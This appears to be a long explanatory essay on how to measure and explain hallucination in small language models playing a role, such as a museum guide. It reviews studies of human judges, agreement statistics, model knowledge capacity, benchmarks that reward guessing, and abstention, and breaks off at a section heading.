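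Some roles call for false statements. In the party game Werewolf, the villagers try to identify a hidden werewolf by talking, and the werewolf lies to survive. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024) describes a program that plays the game by combining a language model with fixed rules. If the program is the werewolf and the seer (a player who can learn another player's identity) exposes it, the program claims to be the real seer. A fact-checker would record that claim as false, although anybody who knows the game would recognize it as a good move.

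Finally, volunteers can start judging without reference answers, which string matching requires. This is useful for open questions, such as whether H4 or a pendulum clock would have done better on a voyage to Jamaica, which may not have a single correct answer. But it helps much less with false answers than with off-topic ones, because a volunteer without a reference answer still has to know the truth or find it.

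### A protocol for the museum

The museum should hide from volunteers which version of the guide wrote each answer, since a volunteer who knows that one version is new may expect it to be better. It should also shuffle the answers, so that fatigue and practice affect every version equally, and mix questions from inside and outside the training domain.

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) describes a careful version of this procedure, in which 35 people compared human and AI tutors without knowing which was which. They first received instructions and a definition of each quality they would judge, such as empathy. They then read 30 pairs of short dialogues in random order, with each tutor's dialogue placed on the left or right at random. They could answer "both are equal", but the researchers told them to do so only when absolutely necessary.

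The written definitions for hallucinations need to separate whether an answer suits the role and the question from whether it states anything false, because lay judges tend to confuse the two. In the test with mismatched answers, Hosking and colleagues told the workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the workers still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence every specific judgement. If so, a volunteer who is annoyed to hear about Canberra in a maritime museum may mark a true statement as false, and the hallucination rate outside the role will look too high. Asking the two questions on separate screens may help, and giving them to separate groups of volunteers would probably help more.

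Volunteers should also be allowed to look things up and given enough time to do it. Sato and colleagues asked their ten judges not to think too deeply and to spend about 30 seconds on each question. That is a reasonable time for judging whether a line of dialogue has personality, but hardly enough for checking a date.

Several volunteers should judge each answer, with the option to choose "cannot tell". Otherwise, a volunteer who doesn't know who commanded the lifeboat in 1894 has to guess. The museum must decide how to count these "cannot tell" verdicts, just as it must for the guide's abstentions. Suppose volunteers mark 12 of 100 answers as false and 70 as free of errors, and can't tell about the other 18. The hallucination rate is 12% of all answers, or 15% of those they decided. If the volunteers are right about the answers they decided, the true rate is between 12% and 30%, depending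 on how many of the other 18 contain errors. The museum should publish all three counts.

### What researchers usually ask instead

Researchers seem to have rarely asked volunteers to mark a small model's answers in a role as hallucinated or off-topic. Research on game characters is an obvious place to look for such studies, because the characters have clear roles and players are plentiful. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on these characters and similar agents in virtual worlds, 37 of which describe developers assigning the role through a prompt. Thirteen papers report hallucination as a safety concern and 26 list it as an open problem, but according to Mian and colleagues, researchers rarely measure it.

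The papers measure the player's experience instead. They use several questionnaires about enjoyment and satisfaction, along with task success rates and measures of word overlap, and results on one scale can't be converted into another. User studies typically have about 25 to 30 participants, often students at one place. Sixteen of the 42 papers don't compare their system with anything, and 33 list the validity of their evaluation as an open question.

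One of the games in the review, *Killer on Board*, runs its characters on a local model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers reported a score of 40.21 on a standard satisfaction questionnaire and acknowledged that the model was too weak to give the characters distinct personalities. The score does not measure how often the characters made things up. Developers in 14 of the papers switched to smaller or lighter models, mostly for speed, and none directly measured how much quality they lost. Mian and colleagues call for experiments that hold the task fixed and track the hallucination rate as the model shrinks.

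In *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026), a typical recent example, 18 participants talked to a game character and then answered four questions about its emotional cues, coherence, human-likeness and personal relevance. All 18 rated it positively. None of the questions covered factual accuracy, so a character could invent the entire history of its village and still do well on all four.

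The studies closest to the museum's problem all have gaps. In *Evaluating performance and trustworthiness of RAG systems for generating administrative text*, Sánchez Navalón, Monserrat Aranda and colleagues tested language models as assistants for citizens dealing with the regional government of Valencia. They included several small models from 2024, and gave every model retrieved passages and an instruction to answer truthfully. People rated the answers to 50 questions against reference answers on a five-point scale, but the paper does not report how many people did this or who they were. GPT-4o had the highest average score. Its lead over Intel's 7-billion-parameter NeuralChat was not statistically significant, but with only 50 questions, that is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

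Their scale can also hide the hallucination rate, because the lowest score covers both answers that admit ignorance and answers that are entirely wrong. A model that always abstained would get the same average as one that always invented an entirely wrong answer. The second-lowest score covers answers with major hallucinations, and the middle score covers partly correct answers that miss the point. All 50 questions had answers in the government's documents, so the test did not cover questions outside the role.

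*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up for their students, has better categories, with separate codes for incorrect content, drifting off the task and refusing too much. But two of the researchers did the human labelling, and a language model helped code the conversations. In *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, Andreasen and Esterle (2025) fine-tuned small models to play a merchant in a game and checked 100 responses from each version for factual accuracy and proper refusals. The best version, built on Mistral 7B, passed 93% of the time. However, a judge model graded the responses and combined accuracy and refusals in one score.

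### Confident errors get past lay judges

Studies of paid crowdworkers give better evidence about whether ordinary people can recognize false statements. In the most relevant experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five language models, two of them small (6 and 13 billion parameters), write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, then marked the errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

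The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, so anyone who relied on their counts would have concluded that teaching a model to express doubt made it less truthful.

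The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are an imperfect standard. They knew what they were testing and may have been able to recognize assertive answers by their tone. They also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction. But their results fit those of another study from the same year, in which the errors were deliberate, so there was less doubt about where they were.

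Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute. They recruited 377 crowdworkers with excellent records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had them choose the better of two answers or declare a tie.

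Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone starts at 1000 here and gains points by winning. If two kinds of answer have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of the first against the second is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. When the workers rated accuracy on its own, short correct answers got 963 and short answers with several major errors got 955. By the formula, the correct answers would score 51% against the false ones, which is close to a coin toss. A group of 20 people with master's degrees rated the same two kinds of answer at 1040 and 787, which corresponds to 81%. These people were better educated than the crowd, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

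The crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones for overall quality, at 1025 to 970. The educated group rated the short correct answers higher, at 1029 to 892. If the museum's guide tends to write at length on subjects it knows little about, volunteers may well prefer its worst answers.

### Judges can also see errors that aren't there

Missed errors make a hallucination rate too low, but careless judging can also make it too high. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 paid crowdworkers to check short hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. The workers had to mark any words that the description contradicted, took out of context or did not mention. Each worker saw eight ordinary examples and two attention checks with glaring errors, such as views across the Hudson River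 from a hotel in Dubai.

Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, even though the researchers had held three trial runs, advised workers to search the description with Ctrl+F, and offered anyone who passed a bonus of £4.60 an hour on top of the basic £8. When experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in the description, since false alarms were more common when the description was long.

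The workers had flagged 42% of the advertisements. If roughly half of those flags were false alarms, the true figure would be closer to 20%, unless the workers also missed errors. The experts couldn't tell whether they had, because they reviewed only passages that someone had marked.

An easier task seems to have gone better. For an earlier set of 120 advertisements, 30 people each had only to say whether the text contained a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither. After the researchers removed those who failed an attention check, 19 to 22 judges per example remained, or about two-thirds. The comparison is rough because this group faced one check rather than two, but it suggests that the museum should ask volunteers to judge a whole short answer before asking them to mark individual words.

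### From paid workers to volunteers

None of these studies had paid and unpaid judges grade the same answers, so applying the results to volunteers takes some guesswork. The rate of failed attention checks probably transfers least well. Workers who are paid per task have a reason to hurry, while a visitor who offers to help a museum may be curious about the subject. But a volunteer loses nothing by clicking through the last twenty answers, and the crowdworkers in these studies had track records that a museum's visitors would lack.

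The tendency to accept confidently stated errors seems more likely to carry over from crowdworkers to volunteers. Even readers who aren't lazy can miss these errors if they don't know the facts and find them tedious to check, which is true of most volunteers as well as most crowdworkers.

Volunteers also often know the people running the test. Sato and colleagues drew most of their ten judges from their own laboratories. The judges did not see which program had written which line, but anyone who had heard about the project could probably have guessed, because one program spoke in character, for example as a princess, and the other spoke plainly. The program that spoke in character scored 4.54 out of 5 for individuality, and the plain one scored 2.52. The difference is probably real, but judges who knew the researchers may have made it larger.

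How well the judges know the role matters too, even when they are judging whether an answer fits. Nine of the ten had played Werewolf at least once, but Sato and colleagues suggested that their program scored only 3.90 for closing a conversation clearly because some judges had not understood what "heading to the voting site" implied. A visitor who has never seen a ship's log could misjudge the museum's guide in the same way.

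### Agreement between judges, and what kappa measures

Researchers usually defend human judgements by reporting how often the judges agreed. Raw agreement is misleading when hallucinations are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

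κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two volunteers judge 100 of the guide's answers as follows.

| | Second volunteer passes | Second volunteer flags |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer passes | 85 | 5 |
| First volunteer flags | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, so p_o is 0.90. Each passes 90% of the answers and flags 10%. If they had done so at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The lower figure makes sense because both flagged only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged.

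Kappa depends on how common the flags are. If the volunteers had agreed on passing 45 answers and flagging 45, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers consider this unfair to judges of rare errors and use other measures. Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the table above. Their AC1 figures of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals therefore can't be compared with kappas from other studies. The gap still indicates that workers found factual errors harder to judge.

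Low kappas are common. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.359 between two people judging a chat agent. A judge model agreed with one of them at 0.444 and with the other at only 0.149, so how reliable it looked depended on which person it was compared with. In *Style Over Substance*, kappa between the crowdworkers and the educated group was 0.08.

The judges could have agreed closely and still been wrong. Suppose 20 of the guide's 100 answers are false. Five are absurd, and the other 15 make the plausible claim that Thomas Mudge built H4. Two volunteers who know nothing about H4 flag only the five absurd answers. Their kappa is 1, which means perfect agreement, but they report a hallucination rate of 5% when the true rate is 20%. Adding a third volunteer who has read a biography of Harrison and correctly flags all 20 would lower the agreement.

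### Three volunteers and thirty questions

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MALM*, used volunteers to judge hallucination, though not for a model in a role. MALM is a component added to existing language models to reduce hallucination. The researchers taught three volunteers, all postgraduate students in computer science, to recognize three types of hallucination: answers that conflict with the question, with themselves or with the facts. For each of 30 questions, the volunteers saw background information, the correct answer and two unlabelled responses, one from a fine-tuned Llama 2 and the other from the same model with MALM, and picked the better response.

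The volunteers chose MALM 21, 19 and 19 times, for an average of 65.6%. With 30 independent questions, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.656 × 0.344 / 30) ≈ 0.087,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 49% to 83%. The result therefore fits a strong preference for MALM, but it just about fits no preference at all. It would be tempting to count 90 judgements instead of 30 questions, which would narrow the interval to between 56% and 75%. But the three volunteers judged the same 30 pairs and mostly agreed, with a reported kappa of 0.81, so the second and third opinions added little new information. To get within five percentage points either way, the researchers would have needed about 350 questions.

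The agreement was probably strong in large part because the volunteers could see the correct answer. Most of the questions in this collection ask for a name or another short fact, so a volunteer only needs to compare the model's answer with the correct one. Jia and colleagues avoided the trouble that crowdworkers had with unfamiliar facts, but they gave up one of the main advantages of using volunteers, who can work without reference answers.

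Volunteers' preferences also don't measure how often a model hallucinates, because a volunteer who has to pick one of two responses will do so even when both are false. For example, Jia and colleagues describe a question about the population of a city with 110,925 inhabitants, to which Llama 2 answered 13,250 and MALM answered 10,000. They count MALM's answer as the closer one, although it is slightly further off.

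The paper also reports a separate hand count of hallucinated answers, which is more useful. Across 100 questions from four collections, the rate fell from 56% with Llama 2 alone to 36% with MALM. On the 25 questions from the collection that the volunteers had worked with, the number fell only from 15 to 13. The samples are too small to prove that the count conflicts with the volunteers' verdict, but they show that a preference of nearly two to one can accompany a small change in the number of hallucinated answers.

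### Training, reference material and a second look by experts

More volunteers per answer will not necessarily fix these problems. Suppose each volunteer has a 60% chance of spotting a certain kind of falsehood, independently of the others. A majority of three will catch 65% of such errors, and a majority of five 68%. But if each has only a 40% chance, a majority of three will catch 35% and a majority of five 32%, so adding volunteers makes the count less accurate. The museum could instead flag an answer whenever any of three volunteers objects, which would catch 78% of the errors even at that 40% chance. But if each volunteer also wrongly flags one true answer in ten, this rule would flag 27% of the true answers. Nor are volunteers' judgments independent in practice, since the same confident tone misleads all of them.

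Training can reduce some of the confusion. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of knowledgeable judges. A half-hour session with worked examples should teach volunteers that "Canberra" is off-topic but true, and that a fluent answer still needs checking. It can't teach them all the facts they need to check answers, such as who commanded the lifeboat. Training also makes volunteers less like ordinary visitors, so their verdicts are a poorer guide to what visitors would believe.

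When volunteers lack the facts to check an answer, the museum can print the relevant catalogue entry beside it. The extract should be short, because crowdworkers often raised false alarms when they had to search a long description. But volunteers will then accept any misprint in the catalogue, and they will have nothing to check an answer against when the catalogue doesn't cover it.

The best way to correct for volunteers' mistakes is to have an expert regrade random samples of both the answers they flagged and the answers they passed. Suppose volunteers judge 1,000 answers and flag 100 as hallucinations. The expert rechecks 50 of the flagged answers and finds 30 false, then rechecks 100 of the passed answers and finds 9 false. Applying those shares to each full group gives 60 hallucinations among the 100 flagged answers and 81 among the 900 passed ones, for an estimated rate of 14.1%, compared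 with the volunteers' 10%.

Most of the hallucinations in this example are among the answers that volunteers passed, so checking only the flagged answers would miss them. The estimate is still imprecise, because nine errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 5% to 16%. That uncertainty alone puts the overall rate between roughly 10% and 21%. The curator may also not know every answer, especially on local subjects that few people have written about.

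The museum should keep the volunteers' original verdicts even after the curator has corrected the total. By this estimate, the guide produced 141 hallucinations, and the volunteers accepted 81 of them (57%) as true. Estimating how many false statements visitors would believe requires judgments from people like them, even if an automatic check can estimate how many the guide makes.

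## The view that the model lacks the knowledge

If a model playing a museum guide invents a commander for the town's lifeboat in 1894, the most obvious explanation is that it didn't know the answer and guessed. On this view, a small model stores fewer facts than a large one and stores rare facts worst, and its training has rewarded it for answering whether or not it knows. Outside the training domain, it knows fewer of the answers but answers just as readily, so more of what it tells visitors is false.

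The *HALOGEN* results fit this view well, since small models nearly matched GPT-4 on summaries but fell far behind on biographies written without a source text. The small models could apparently use a supplied text almost as well as GPT-4 but had stored far fewer facts.

### How much a small model can store

Researchers measure a model's storage in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so a birthday, one of 365 days, takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies, which let them calculate exactly how much information the training text contained. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. John Morris and colleagues, who trained models on random strings in 2025, put the limit at about 3.6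 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. If a typical fact takes 50 bits, enough to identify a person and a date, that is 280 million facts, or 40 million for a 1-billion-parameter model. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity of the models in the 2024 study, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. So the copy on the museum's tablet might hold only a third as much as the original.

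These are upper limits for clean, heavily repeated text, and a real model also has to store grammar, style and a lot of low-quality web text. Even so, lack of space alone is probably a poor explanation for the lifeboat error, since one more name would easily fit. More likely, the name appeared on only a few web pages. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error in predicting the training text, and a fact that appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times as much in that average as one that appears once. A model without room for every fact therefore stores the common ones at the expense of the rare ones, and a small model runs out of room sooner.

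A larger model should therefore help with facts that were in the training text but that the small model didn't retain, though it can't help with facts that no text contained.

### What facts seen once reveal

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out how many errors to expect from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

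The argument uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method uses that share, 20%, to estimate the chance that one more statement, collected the same way, would concern somebody the text had not covered. The model cannot work out that person's birthday. If it names a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, so it should be wrong about 20% of the time overall.

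The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, s is 0.20, 2/E is about 0.005 and the term with N is about 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less δ. With only a few thousand statements, the term with N would exceed 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing.

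The number of facts that appear only once in the training text matters because it indicates how many other facts the text left out. The result doesn't mean that models get the facts they have seen once wrong, and a model might memorise all of them. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum error rate. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had already linked hallucination to facts seen once, but its analysis included neither questions nor the option of saying "I don't know".

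The formula also assumes that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. It fails in the museum, where the local lifeboat makes up a far larger share of visitors' questions than of the text on the web.

The last term, δ, limits how far the result applies to the models people use. It measures the gap between how often a model gives the answers it rates as fairly likely and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. But a model that declined every question it couldn't answer would have a large δ, and the result would no longer guarantee a minimum error rate.

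The result therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, while a museum would normally use a model that its developer had trained further to hold conversations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". According to a talk on the paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, further training could likewise reduce hallucination to zero in principle.

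### Why guessing pays

Further training hasn't eliminated hallucination, according to Kalai and colleagues, because developers compare their models on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so it should guess whenever p is above zero.

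Now suppose the test deducts c points for each wrong answer. The average score for guessing becomes

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If the guide has narrowed the lifeboat's commander down to five equally likely names, p is 0.2, and any penalty above a quarter of a point makes abstaining the better choice. To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). That comes to 1 point for 50% confidence, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but by its own formula that corresponds to 67%.)

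Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale could still rank that response below an answer containing hallucinations. They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little while the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

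The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish how much hallucination the tests cause. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models with and without a penalty. Developers can also optimise for something other than public test scores, and some evidently do. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors but still does so.

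### References in thinly covered fields

If missing knowledge causes hallucination, models should invent more on subjects that their training text barely covers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and looked them up in three databases. The models fabricated 26.6% of the references in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that training coverage explains the order. AI researchers put their papers online for free, while structural engineers mostly publish in subscription journals.

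This is an inference, since Naser did not measure what any model had seen in training. The ten models included OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Small 3, and none was an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters or fewer. The databases could also have produced part of the pattern. One of the three, Semantic Scholar, is strongest in computer science and biomedicine, so a real paper on welded steel may have been harder to find than one on chatbots.

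The definition of fabrication was strict as well. A reference counted as real only if it scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a database entry. Of the references counted as fabricated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web access checked 75 references in that range, it classified 71 as real. Counting that range as real lowers Mistral Small 3's rate from 48.3% to 18.1%. Only 6% of the fabricated references bore no resemblance to any known publication. The models seem to have memorized parts of real references and filled in the rest, which suggests partial knowledge more than a lack of it.

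Comparisons within a field avoid some of the trouble with databases. All ten models fabricated a larger share of references when Naser asked for recent papers (74.1% overall) than when he asked for foundational ones (55.0%). Other texts cite a foundational paper for decades, while a recent one may have appeared in very few documents before training ended. (Both figures are higher than the rate for any field, but the field rates probably include references that models picked from a supplied list of real papers.) Naser also cites a study of GPT-4o in mental health research. The model fabricated 6% of references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions.

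The models also appeared to be guessing at references. References that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. The instructions probably encouraged guessing, because they told the models to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed.

### Indian languages and the smallest Gemma models

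*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on about 10,000 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Eight of the nine question types asked the same questions in every language. The models included five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. These are their results with English instructions.

| Gemma 3 parameters | Answers in the wrong language | Exact score | Lenient score |
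|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 47% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 42% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 4 billion | 22% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12 billion | 22% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 27 billion | 23% | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The lenient score allows for small spelling differences and gives credit for a correct answer in the wrong language. The researchers call a wrong-language answer a "language hallucination", but it may be true, so it is closer to an off-topic answer. The two smallest models gave about twice as many wrong-language answers as the others. Beyond 4 billion parameters, the number of these answers stopped falling, while the scores continued to rise.

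The rising scores reflect mathematics, logic and putting jumbled words in order as well as stored facts, and on most of the questions admitting ignorance would score no better than giving a false answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.42, slightly higher than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, partly because it scored above 0.8 in mathematics, where most models scored below 0.3.

Comparing results on two sets of factual questions gives better evidence about coverage. The larger Gemma models beat Krutrim-2, an Indian model trained mainly on Indian languages, on general facts, but Krutrim-2 did better on facts about India. This reversal could come from a difference in training text, but wouldn't come from one in general ability. The gap on Indian facts was small, though, and Terdalkar and colleagues did not measure what was in the models' training text.

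The language results support this view less than they first appear to. Models generally did best in English and worst in Odia, and Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.58 in English and between 0.26 and 0.33 in the Indian languages. A model that answers a question correctly in English has stored the fact, so if it fails on the Odia version, it either can't retrieve the fact when asked in Odia or can't express it. Mistranslation may account for part of the gap, because a language model translated most of the questions and bilingual reviewers checked only about a tenth of them. Still, the gap resembles the Icelandic results described earlier, where models made many errors even when the prompt contained the answer.

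### Errors with the answer in the prompt

A small model can make things up even when the source text is in English and included in the prompt. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) asked open-weight models to copy the exact words that expressed emotion in sentences from podcasts and recorded monologues. It counted a quotation as hallucinated if it did not appear in the sentence, ignoring capitals and punctuation. On single sentences, the rate was 16.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B.

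Every word the model needed was in the prompt, so missing facts can't explain these errors. Some of the errors may be trivial, since changing a single word was enough to make a quotation count as hallucinated. Size doesn't fully explain them either, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 3-billion one, and the Qwen models consistently had the lowest hallucination rates.

Kalai and colleagues allow for errors of this kind and attribute them to "poor models". A model may be unable to represent a pattern however much text it has seen. They give the example of an old type of language model that predicted each word from the previous two. It couldn't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If the two were equally common, it would be wrong at least half the time.

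If the museum's guide misquotes a label that retrieval has placed in its prompt, adding labels to the catalogue won't fix the problem. A better model might fix it, and so might a program that checks each quotation against the label.

### Knowing less and abstaining less

A hallucination rate combines how much a model knows with how readily it guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions, guesses on a share g of the rest, and always guesses wrong, then

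hallucination rate = (1 − q) × g.

Suppose a model playing a museum guide can answer 80% of questions about famous clocks and 10% of those about local lifeboats, and guesses wrongly on 90% of the questions it can't answer. It will hallucinate on 18% of the clock questions and 81% of the lifeboat questions. This rise comes entirely from missing knowledge. If the museum then gets the model to guess on only 20% of the lifeboat questions it can't answer, the rate falls back to 18%, even though its knowledge of lifeboats hasn't changed.

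Among the ten models Naser tested, GPT-5-mini had the lowest fabrication rate, 11.4%, and Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 56.8%. Yet they produced similar numbers of real references, 3,149 and 2,949. With looser matching, Haiku produced over 60% more real references than GPT-5-mini and nearly five times as many false ones. GPT-5-mini's rate seems to be low because it produced fewer references, so the result is not evidence that it knew more papers.

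Researchers can study abstention separately by asking about things nobody could know. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist by recombining pieces of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that occurred in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. A judge model classified each answer as an abstention or not, and saying the thing didn't exist counted as abstaining. Any other answer counted as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate was calculated over all the questions asked.

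The table shows the percentage of answers that were hallucinations in two samples of about 1,000 names each, averaged here over the four kinds of question.

| | Invented technical terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22 | 21 |

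Larger Qwen models did better up to 14 billion parameters. This could support the missing-knowledge view, since a model that has learned more real names may be better at detecting an unfamiliar one. But the 32-billion-parameter model lost about half of that improvement on technical terms, and on events, works and places it did about as badly as the smallest model. The larger Llama was also much worse than the smaller one. These larger models presumably know more than the smaller ones, so the most likely explanation is that they have a stronger tendency to answer.

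Models of similar size differed even more. Across the full set of names, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. A difference in stored facts can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap on things that don't exist. The wording of the question also mattered. Gemma failed to abstain 33% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether an invented technical term existed, and 87% of the time when they asked what the term meant. Gemma could often identify a term as unreal but still defined it when the question assumed it was real.

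A model may get a low hallucination rate on this test partly because it abstains too readily. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models, which abstained most on invented names, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Abstentions can also contain false statements, which the hallucination rate does not count. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained a false statement about something else, such as a related term.

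The test has some bearing on rare subjects. Jung and Gonen also asked about real subjects that occurred at most 15 times in their text collection, and about common ones that occurred at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare subjects and at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. These combinations came from only eight models, so the evidence is weaker than 64 combinations would suggest. Still, a model that readily describes an invented festival is probably unreliable about an obscure real one.

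The results for specialised models are the hardest to reconcile with this view. Further training on medical or legal text should teach a model more of the real terms in its field, making invented terms easier to recognise. Jung and Gonen compared three such models with general models of the same family and size, using invented terms from the relevant field.

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
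|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

MedGemma did much better than its base model, though it still answered nearly half the questions as if the terms were real. Both specialised Mistral models did worse than their base models. Jung and Gonen did not report each model's knowledge of real terms, so the specialised Mistral models may have learned little. It seems more likely that they learned plenty of medicine and law and also became more prone to answer, perhaps because of their training examples.

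## The view that fine-tuning for a role teaches the model to invent

Suppose the museum's thousand training examples include a question about who carved the figurehead in the entrance hall. The staff know from the archive that a local joiner, Samuel Pratt, carved it in 1868, but the fact wasn't in the pretraining text. Training has to make the correct answer more probable. Storing the fact about Pratt would help with one example, while making the model more likely to answer any such question with a plausible name and date would help with hundreds. On this view, fine-tuning mostly has the second effect, so the guide learns what a good answer looks like without learning to check whether it has the facts for one. This could be why further training on medicine and law made two Mistral models more likely to define terms that don't exist.

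Such a habit would raise g in the formula (1 − q) × g, where g is the share of questions the guide guesses on among those it cannot answer, but would not change its knowledge, q. If g rose from 60% to 95%, the hallucination rate would rise from 12% to 19% on clock questions, where q is 80%, and from 54% to about 86% on the less familiar lifeboat questions, where q is 10%.

OpenAI's John Schulman and others had suggested by 2023 that fine-tuning on new facts might encourage hallucination. Two experiments tested the idea in 2024.

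### What happens as a model learns facts it lacked

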